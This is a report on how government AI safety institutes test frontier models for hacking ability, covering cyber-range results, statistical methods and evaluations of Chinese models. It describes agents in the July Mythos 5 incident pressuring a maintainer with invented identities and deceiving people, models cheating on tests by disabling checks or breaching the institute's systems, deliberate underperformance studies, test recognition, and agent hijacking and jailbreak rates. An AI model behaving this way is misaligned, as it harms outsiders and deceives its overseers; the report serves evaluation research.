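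The range imitates the internal network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its computers. Each model started on a machine connected to the network but had no login. The testers told it to gain administrative control of the research section and gave it no further guidance (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

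GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an unrelated fault in the testing equipment ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, though headlines focused on its best run, which took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

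At the median price, all 12 runs of the newer model cost around $2,000, which is little compared with five months of work on the range. The median run used 73.1 million tokens, 29 times the 2.5 million that UK AISI allows on its short tasks, and even the $50 run probably used about 20 million. Under the 2.5 million limit, the testers would almost certainly have recorded 12 failures and wrongly concluded that the network was safe from this model.

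The same doubt applies to GPT-5.6 Sol. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

The testers also misconfigured the router, which let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world. The models still had no login, but they were in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. The test is therefore much better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can get into one. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

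The error apparently applied to all three models, so it can't explain why two succeeded and one didn't. It does slightly weaken the institute's conclusion that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for hacking. One criterion for that rating is the ability to devise and carry out a complete new attack on a well-defended target, and these attacks skipped part of the first stage. However, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools to get through the rest, behavior the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges.

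The lack of defenders matters more. Zero Energy had automated protection, but no person or AI system was watching for an intruder or responding to alarms. GPT-6 Astra typically worked for almost two days, which would give a competent security team a lot of time to notice something. The result shows that both models can find a way through a carefully designed network that nobody is guarding, but not that they could stay hidden or do serious damage on a guarded one.

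The test also does not show that defenders would have stopped the models. No defenders were monitoring them, so the models did not need to avoid detection. They might have behaved differently if the task had required stealth.

Several smaller differences from real networks make the result harder to apply. According to Zorz, the testers had turned off one Windows security feature because it worked badly in their simulation, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no cloud services and no employees. The models therefore had fewer ways in, since they had nobody to trick, but also less to search through. Thesis9 quotes the institute's advice to read the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for the models' abilities, since better tools or a human partner could improve their performance, but not for the danger to an actual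 company, which also depends on the defenders and on the safeguards that the testers had switched off.

### How much changed after April?

The Last Ones, the simulation that Mythos Preview completed in April, has 32 steps. It represents an attack on a small, weakly defended company, and its designers built in a route for the model to find.

| Model | Range | Planted route | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
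| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | Yes | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | Yes | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | Yes | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | No | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | No | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | No | 12 of 12 |

In about seven months, the best published result went from three successes in 10 on an easy network to 12 in 12 on a hard one. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reasonably calls this a rapid advance. Its size is hard to measure because the institute can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is. The institute also hasn't published a result for any Anthropic model on that range, so readers can't tell from the table whether OpenAI's models are ahead. It expects to test other companies' models there later.

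The institute had also expected the range to last much longer. Models solved Zero Energy the first time the institute used it. A test that every new model passes can still show which models work faster or more cheaply, but not which are better at hacking. To measure that, the testers need a harder range, and the last one took them five months to build.

### When the test itself does harm

A hacking test gives a capable model a target, tools and a reason to keep trying, usually with some of its safeguards off. If the model can also reach the internet, a badly designed test can affect people who aren't involved in it.

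The Mythos 5 incident took place at UK AISI between 25 and 28 July 2026, while staff were comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions, in 10 of those runs, that went beyond the task and targeted real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

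In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. Agents also tried to deceive other people, and one left public messages offering to cooperate, which later agents found and used. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, although it said some actions had limited effects and that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped something worse.

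In July, the agents acted through the internet access that the testers had given them for downloading tools. They did not break out of the sandbox, the sealed environment in which they run. The institute had studied that danger closely, and in March it had published a benchmark for measuring whether agents can break out.

Some of the task instructions were also wrong, and led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going outside the intended limits. This may have encouraged the behaviour but doesn't fully explain it, because agents did similar things in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against other people, because the institute thought models with alignment training didn't need that instruction. The institute admits it was too slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as models improved.

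It also had no system for watching the runs as they happened. On 28 July, up to three days after the first of these actions, its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff then stopped every run within about an hour, but the agents had already contacted real people.

OpenAI told Scientific American, for its article *AI agents went rogue again*, that the test conditions "do not reflect ordinary use". That is true, and the institute makes the same point. But it is only limited reassurance, because developers also run powerful models internally with fewer safeguards, and the institute notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported incidents of their own. Anthropic's spokesperson called for stronger shared standards for building and securing test environments.

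The institute can't say how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere, or whether the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. A later experiment suggests that the problem extends beyond Mythos 5. On 28 September UK AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of the same general kind more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

After the incident, the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. The pause was still in force when the institute tested GPT-6 Astra in early September, so it presumably skipped some of the hacking tests that mattered most for that model.

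UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that most testing could resume that week. The institute had made the three changes it promised in August, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. Testers must now justify internet access for each test, and finer controls limit what an agent can reach. Live monitoring can flag or block an action during a run. The institute also designs tests assuming that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

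These controls make a test somewhat less realistic, because a human attacker can look things up and download tools. Zero Energy ran without internet access, so the Astra models might have done even better with access. The range also had its router error, despite the new checks on test design. This time the error distorted part of the result, but the agents could not reach anyone outside because they had no connection.

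## Published tools and statistical methods

UK AISI runs many of its tests with Inspect, its framework for testing language models, which it released as free software in May 2024. It has since published more of its tools, and CAISI has written guidance on running tests and reporting the scores.

### Inspect

A tester using Inspect has to supply a dataset, a solver and a scorer, according to TechRepublic's launch article, *U.K.'s AI Safety Institute Launches Open-Source Testing Platform*. The dataset holds the tasks and their correct answers. The solver controls how the model works on each task, which can mean a single reply or a long session with tools. The scorer compares the result with the correct answer.

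Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can find a password that an employee left in a log file. The dataset needs only one entry, which pairs an instruction to find the password with the correct answer, "heron-42". The solver gives the model a command line and lets it work until it submits an answer or uses up 100,000 tokens. The model's commands run in a sandbox, here a small simulated computer with a few hundred log files and no internet connection. The scorer checks whether the model submitted "heron-42", and Inspect logs the whole session. The tester can then repeat the task ten times, or run it on another company's model.

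A realistic hacking test has the same parts, but the sandbox is much harder to build. The AI Security Institute found that some existing sandboxes could run Python code securely but didn't let the model access the internet or the file system, so it built its own sandboxes and released them too.

UK AISI now develops Inspect with Meridian Labs, and the *Inspect* documentation lists more than 200 ready-made tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, dropped its own framework after trying Inspect for three months. METR, which measures how well AI agents handle long tasks, built its testing platform on Inspect. Some other governments also use it, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, which doesn't name them.

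The June 2026 playbook covers the infrastructure around a test. It explains how to write and isolate tests, track requests to model providers and their cost, set up researchers' machines, and run the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer. A new institute could save months by following it.

### Guidance from NIST and CAISI

In January 2026, CAISI released NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks scored by software), for public comment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides the advice into choosing a benchmark that fits the purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Princeton researchers responded with findings on whether agents perform consistently when testers repeat a task (Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026)). In August, NIST published a draft four-stage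 method for organisations that want to design their own tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

Members of the international network of institutes (NAAIMES) have published three joint testing exercises, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). In July the network agreed its own advice on automated tests (NAAIMES, 2026). The advice does not cover building new tests, attacks on safeguards, problems specific to testing agents, or interpreting results. Those are most of the hard parts of a pre-release test, so the agreement is narrower than the phrase "international best practice" suggests.

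NIST's *New Report*, which introduced CAISI's statistical guide, NIST AI 800-3, in February 2026, distinguishes two things a score of 80 out of 100 might mean. "Benchmark accuracy" is how well the model does on those 100 questions, so the only uncertainty is whether it would answer differently next time. "Generalized accuracy" is how well it would do on all questions of that kind, so the tester must also allow for chance in which 100 questions were included. This makes the margin of error wider, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy. A government almost always wants to know generalized accuracy, because attackers won't limit themselves to the institute's questions.

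The guide recommends a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. This usually gives narrower margins of error than a simple average but requires more assumptions. CAISI tried it on 22 models and three public benchmarks. On one benchmark, a set of science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Testers should therefore be careful about describing a model's ability by the kind of person who could do the same task.

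### What ten attempts can show

If the model finds the password in six attempts out of ten, its true success rate could be well above or below 60%. A common way to express this is the Wilson interval. For an observed rate p in n attempts, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.6 and n = 10, the formula gives 0.572 ± 0.260, or about 31% to 83%. Three successes in ten give about 11% to 60%, so the intervals for Claude Mythos Preview's two results on The Last Ones overlap a great deal. With 60 successes in 100 attempts, the interval shrinks to between 50% and 69%.

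A model that fails ten times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%, at one-sided 95% confidence. If the true rate is p, the chance of ten straight failures is (1 − p)^10, which falls to 5% when p is about 26%. A hundred straight failures would lower the limit to 3%. By the same reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy imply a true rate of at least 78% under the conditions tested.

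Samples stay small because long tests are expensive. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, took 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000, or less than $2 per run. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price per run on Zero Energy, the same number of runs would cost about $3.7 million.

Testers can also report either how often a model succeeds on a single attempt or whether it succeeds at least once in many. Two models that both solve 50% of tasks on a single attempt can have very different success rates over many attempts. Suppose one always solves the same half of the tasks, while the other has an even chance on every task. With ten attempts at each task, the first still solves half of them, while the second solves 99.9% (1 − 0.5^10). CAISI's method helps distinguish these cases because it separates variation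 between questions from inconsistency on the same question.

A company that wants a model to run its payroll needs to know how often a single attempt succeeds. A hacker can usually keep trying and will know when something works, so the best result from many attempts is a better guide to the risk of hacking. It is a poor guide when the attacker can't tell which attempt succeeded. For example, someone with ten different recipes for a pathogen, one of them correct, still has to work out which one it is.

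To make good use of a limited number of runs, UK AISI has a tool that stops repeating a task once the estimated success rate is precise enough or has stopped changing. It requires more data if the rate seems to be below 1%, because testers may be looking for a single rare success. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that the tool cut planned runs by 57% to 97% without changing the scores. Those trials used public benchmarks such as mathematics questions and writing tasks. An institute that can do only ten runs of a cyber range has far fewer runs to cut.

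### Models that cheat

More attempts reduce the effect of chance, but they don't help if the model keeps getting the answer in a way the testers didn't intend. CAISI used a second AI model to search its old logs for this, and people then checked each successful case. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations*, from late 2025, reports that on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking puzzles, GPT-5 found the answer online three times and OpenAI's older o3 did so once. On 498 tasks that involved fixing real software, o3 looked up a newer version of the code in two, and o4-mini passed five by means such as disabling the failing check.

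In another test, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a specific flaw that would send a server into an endless loop. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding. The scoring software counted this as a success.

CAISI found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, but that attempts were much more common. NIST (2025) adds that loopholes make comparisons between models unfair, because a model that sticks to the intended task gets a lower score than one that exploits them.

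In July 2026, UK AISI measured how often models tried to cheat in its own hacking tests. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.4's rate comes from 67 of 475 runs, which gives a Wilson interval of about 11% to 18%. The rates for GPT-5.5 (11.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%) fall inside that interval, so the figures don't establish which OpenAI model tries to cheat most often. The real uncertainty is larger, because repeated runs of one badly designed task aren't independent.

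UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that asking models about their cheating did little to help detect it, since they described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading their reasoning was also unreliable, because Claude Opus 4.7 wrote none in 87% of cheating cases. UK AISI therefore has people review transcripts before it publishes a capability result. It believes that undetected cheating has not inflated its published scores, but it can't be certain.

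### Scores that are too low

The token limit in a test can affect the result as much as the choice of model. UK AISI estimates a model's "time horizon" for hacking, which is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. According to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon from about two hours to 14 hours. Across models released over the previous year, the upward trend in time horizons was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit. Results at the lower limit alone would therefore have understated both the danger and how fast it was growing.

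*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of token budgets on scores more widely, with up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and five runs per task. Newer models usually gained more from a large budget, but medical questions barely benefited from more tokens. Repeated submissions helped on every benchmark, and on some of them, telling the model whether each answer was right made a large difference. It is sensible to report a curve of scores against budgets, which also shows what a poorly funded attacker could do.

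Low scores can have mundane causes, such as refusals and faulty tools. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that UK AISI staff found both when they analysed 6,390 transcripts. AISI has since released two programs, Inspect Scout and Transect, that help testers read through transcripts.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators would notice a model that underperforms on purpose. A red team produced five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless decoys with strange habits, such as switching languages. A blue team had to find the two underperforming models. After 160 hours, it had flagged all three decoys and missed one of the real cases, so it had classified one of the five models correctly. After another 80 hours, with permission to retrain the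 models, it got two right, fewer than the 2.5 that tossing a coin for each model would average.

Retraining on a single correct example from the test restored both underperforming models to their full ability. Some decoys improved too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was holding back, but retraining may still be enough for a tester who only wants an accurate score. UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that outside testers often lack the access to retrain a model, and that the method may not work for open-ended tasks with no perfect answer to demonstrate. A password is also a crude substitute for a model that decides for itself to underperform. Such a model might resist retraining better, or might reveal in its reasoning that it is underperforming.

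*White Box Control at UK AISI* reports that UK AISI also searched its past test runs and found no overt signs of deliberate underperformance. This is only mildly reassuring, because the blue team did badly even when it knew what it was looking for.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that realises it is in a test may behave better than it would in real use. This is a particular problem for tests of conduct, such as whether a model would sabotage safety research. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company and found no sabotage. But when it could reason first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in 36.3% of cases that it might be in a test, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

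These rates are a minimum, since a model can detect a test without mentioning it. The researchers therefore also showed models pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asked which was the test. On ordinary coding work the best model was right only 62% of the time, so the simulation was fairly convincing. The sabotage scenarios were easier to identify. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports that in April 2026, after the institute had expanded the set to 297 scenarios, every model it tested could reliably tell them from real use when asked.

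The problem had become worse by the autumn. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that when UK AISI recreated the July incident in simulation, it left GPT-6 Astra out of some results because the model recognised the simulation too often. The researchers still advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even if the model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 had said that real people were simulated. Good behaviour deserves much less weight if the model has recognised the test.

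### What outsiders can check

Several of these findings don't rely on a single institute's reports. CAISI and UK AISI independently found cheating, using different tests, and cheating also badly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular, a security company, also saw success on hard hacking tasks rise sharply, and its work with UK AISI pointed to the same effect of small budgets. Much of the study by McFadyen and colleagues uses public benchmarks and Inspect, so another team with enough money could repeat it. Taylor and colleagues released their models and some of their logs, but their result comes from only one blue team.

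Other numbers are harder to check. The 14-hour time horizon comes from UK AISI's own hacking tasks, and the comparison of tests with real use relied on private coding sessions by its staff. CAISI hasn't published some of the tasks in its version of the test that GPT-4o beat by flooding a server.

Private tasks at least stop models from looking up the answers, as GPT-5 did on Cybench. In July 2026, NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation, which gives developers common scoring but tests their models on unseen data, according to Defense One (2026). The programme starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it doesn't yet test for dangerous abilities.

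But keeping a test private also hides its mistakes from outsiders. CVE-Bench, the public test on which CAISI based its own version, had loopholes that its developers found and fixed. They published the fixes, which CAISI then planned to adopt. UK AISI's staff had to find the faults in their private tests themselves. In one case they had accidentally made a hacking task impossible, and a model trying to cheat ran code on an outside service to get into the institute's systems and set off a security alert.

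An institute can keep its test questions secret and still publish the number of tasks and attempts, the token limits, the model version, the margins of error, and the number of transcripts people read. It could also release old questions once every new model solves them. For questions that must stay secret, it could let a few outside reviewers see the tasks and the full logs, as UK AISI agreed to do with METR for the transcripts of the July incident.

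## Testing Chinese and other foreign models

CAISI doesn't have to negotiate access to most leading Chinese models, because their developers publish the weights. It can run a model on its own cloud servers, which also keeps its secret test questions from the developer. However, testing usually begins after the model is public, when criminals can download it too and it is too late to delay the launch or recall the weights.

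A pre-release test mainly helps the developer fix its model, while a report on a Chinese model mostly informs companies choosing what to use and officials making trade policy. For example, in November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party used a NIST finding in a joint report warning that American firms increasingly depend on cheap Chinese models. The committees had requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

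### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and others built privately with universities and federal agencies.

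The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in hacking and software engineering, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank hawkish on China, said that DeepSeek came close to parity in science and mathematics. That fits the science and knowledge scores better than the mathematics scores. In a December 2025 CAISI table, V3.1 trails GPT-5 by less than one point on a broad knowledge test, but scores 78% to GPT-5's 92% on a set of competition mathematics problems.

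CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. That model was GPT-5 mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

DeepSeek's models did worse on security. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, to divert it from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, followed such instructions 12 times as often as the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

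CAISI then asked politically sensitive questions and counted how often the answers repeated CCP narratives that it considered inaccurate or misleading. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many as the American ones. V3.1's rates were fairly low, at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models, according to Ticong (2025) in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

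### Later evaluations

CAISI next tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025. It was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but CAISI judged it only a modest improvement on V3.1. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of the CCP's talking points when tested in Chinese, compared with 7% in English. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions, so these figures can't be compared with the September ones.

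CAISI (2026) dropped the political questions and security tests from its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May, and covered only ability and cost. It placed V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. The cost finding also reversed, with V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

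In July, CAISI again included security tests in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, is a Beijing company. None of the public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and it withstood CAISI's custom attacks better than other open-weight models, though less well than closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused the 10 tasks that involved building working exploits without any malicious framing. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. The assessment contains no political measure.

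Later that month the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, after its launch on 16 July but before the planned release of its weights. According to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the hosting set-up limited the institutes to a few hacking tests. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 in The Last Ones, a simulated attack which Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete, in April. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of 10 attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so.

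### How to turn a score into months

The simplest way to calculate a lag is to find an older closed model that does about as well and subtract the release dates. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) uses this method. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks.

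From these comparisons, UK AISI concluded that recent open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. That estimate is slightly generous to DeepSeek. On a cyber range called The Last Ones, its V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier for hacking, so V4 Pro's lag on that test must be more than seven months. UK AISI treats its cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

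CAISI's method is more elaborate. As in CAISI's statistical guide, it estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The model's chance of success is then

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI rescales the abilities so that a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of success by 10. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 90% of the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 39% of the time. CAISI plots the scores against release dates to see when American models were at the same level. For V4 Pro, the closest match was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

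How far DeepSeek's V4 Pro trails American models depends a lot on the tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, it looked about as good as American models released only two months before it. CAISI's three mathematics tests barely affect its result, because V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored at least 96% on each. Most of the gap comes from tests of hacking and abstract reasoning, and from a private programming test called PortBench, on which V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Keeping a test private makes it harder to train for, but also prevents DeepSeek from checking it.

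A model's measured lag also depends on the subject tested. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, on general ability, which put it six months behind, and matched Opus 4.6 on hacking, which put it four months behind. The hacking result agrees with the one UK AISI got using different tasks.

A lag in months also can't be used to predict when the next jump in capability will reach open-weight models. UK AISI warned in July that its result did not show whether open-weight models would soon match Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet.

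### Did anyone else get the same results?

Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, a public benchmark that CAISI also uses. The benchmark contains 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model gets up to 16 points per flaw, depending on how much control its attack code gains.

GLM-5.3 first scored an average of 0.61 points, far below the older GLM-5.2. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, the testers found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had not submitted its code for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings, mostly related to how the test software handled the model's earlier reasoning, and the average rose to 8.34.

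| Model | Japan's institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33% | 38% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Not tested | 57% |
| GLM-5.3 | 52% | About 61% |

The table shows scores as a share of the maximum, after the Japanese correction. CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task for GLM-5.3, while the Japanese testers usually made one, so CAISI's higher score for the model isn't surprising. CAISI's figures for GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest that on this benchmark an open-weight model caught up with Mythos Preview in about five months.

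Private testers broadly agree that GLM-5.3 is a large step. The security company Irregular found that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques all failed against protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so their comparison with Claude needs independent replication more than their other findings do.

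At least one private test suggests a smaller gap than the governments found. In *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, GLM-5.1, which is even older than GLM-5.2, beat Opus 4.6 at finding and exploiting flaws across 10 scenarios. The sample is small, but the testers had discovered the flaws themselves, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank.

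The Japanese correction is also relevant to how fast governments should publish. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, proposes that the Commerce Department release a security assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese launch. CAISI took 22 days to finish its assessment of GLM-5.2 and another nine to publish it (CAISI, 2026). That is slow for a company that has already installed the model. But the Japanese run alone used more than 74 hours of model time, and a government that had published the first score would have told defenders that GLM-5.3 was almost harmless. A quick notice marked as preliminary, like the one on Kimi K3, seems a better compromise.

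### Were the comparisons fair?

An obvious weakness of the 2025 cost comparison is that CAISI compared DeepSeek's best model with one of OpenAI's smaller ones, and the announcement simply concluded that DeepSeek models cost more than comparable American models. The choice was defensible, because a buyer wants the cheapest model that can do the job. In 2026, CAISI used a clearer rule, excluding American models that did significantly worse than DeepSeek's V4 Pro or cost significantly more per token. That left only GPT-5.4 mini, and CAISI reported that V4 Pro was usually cheaper.

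The ability comparison is harder to defend as a guide for buyers. A company that wants to run a model on its own servers can't choose GPT-5, because OpenAI doesn't publish its weights. In 2025, its American option among the models tested was gpt-oss. DeepSeek V3.1 beats gpt-oss on all six non-hacking benchmarks in CAISI's December table and loses on both hacking benchmarks, so "lagging behind" was mostly wrong for that buyer.

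*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76% for leading American models that the institutes did not name. Readers therefore can't judge the choice of comparison models.

Another objection is that in CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, the American models had their classifiers switched on, as they would for ordinary customers, while the Chinese models ran from downloaded weights with no added protection. CAISI warns that Z.ai's and DeepSeek's own services might give different results, especially on security. The unprotected version is the right one to test for someone who hosts the model, and certainly for an attacker, but it may not be for a customer of DeepSeek's service. Even for that customer, the difference seems small. *Security Stress Test*, from the research group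 FAR.AI, describes jailbreaks of V4 Pro through DeepSeek's official service that worked at least 98% of the time.

*DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, accused DeepSeek's app of sending users' data to China. CAISI can't confirm or refute this by testing the model weights on its own machines. The developer Eric Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, objects that CAISI's 2025 report contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft by the models. He is right, and a model being easy to hijack doesn't show that its developer meant harm. But the benchmarks didn't search thoroughly for backdoors, so the report doesn't clear DeepSeek either.

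### Politics in a security report

Measuring political slant is reasonable. A school or newspaper would want to know that a model's account of Taiwan changes with the language of the question, and Chinese developers have to satisfy their own government's tests of political content. But political slant isn't a security flaw in the way that vulnerability to hijacking is, and reporting both under the same headline makes it easy for readers to treat a censored answer as evidence of sabotage. CAISI also tests only for CCP narratives, so its results can show that DeepSeek repeats more of them, but not which country's models are more politically biased overall.

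The more serious worry is that the testers work for the Commerce Department, which publishes their results and gains politically when Chinese models do badly. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the 2025 evaluation by announcing that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". His department promotes American technology abroad and keeps the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign companies, including Zhipu.

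Defenders of the report told Axios that it confirmed long-standing warnings about Chinese models, which is a weak reply to a charge of bias. CAISI's later findings are a better reply, since it reported that V4 Pro was cheap, that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking and that GLM-5.3 was dangerous because it was so capable. The Japanese and British results also make it unlikely that CAISI invented its main findings on hacking, though they don't cover the 2025 figures for hijacking or political narratives.

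Selective publication remains a problem even if every number is right. CAISI published three assessments of Chinese models between July and September 2026, after the June executive order that led officials to pause its public reports. The pause either began after these assessments or didn't apply to Chinese models. Either way, the public has seen much more of CAISI's findings on Chinese models than on American ones.

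### Restrictions in other countries

Most early restrictions abroad had little to do with tests like CAISI's. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 because it was dissatisfied with the company's answers about personal data. Australia barred DeepSeek's products from government devices days later, and South Korea suspended new downloads of the app for about two months.

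These measures can protect users' data, but they don't affect anyone who runs the weights privately. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

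## Other national institutes and joint testing exercises

Japan's institute could test GLM-5.3 because the developer had published the weights, and it could check its scores against CAISI's because both used a public benchmark. Most institutes outside Britain and the United States also test models that are already available, often in languages or for uses that UK AISI and CAISI barely cover. There is little public evidence that they get access to unreleased ones.

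### What each institute does

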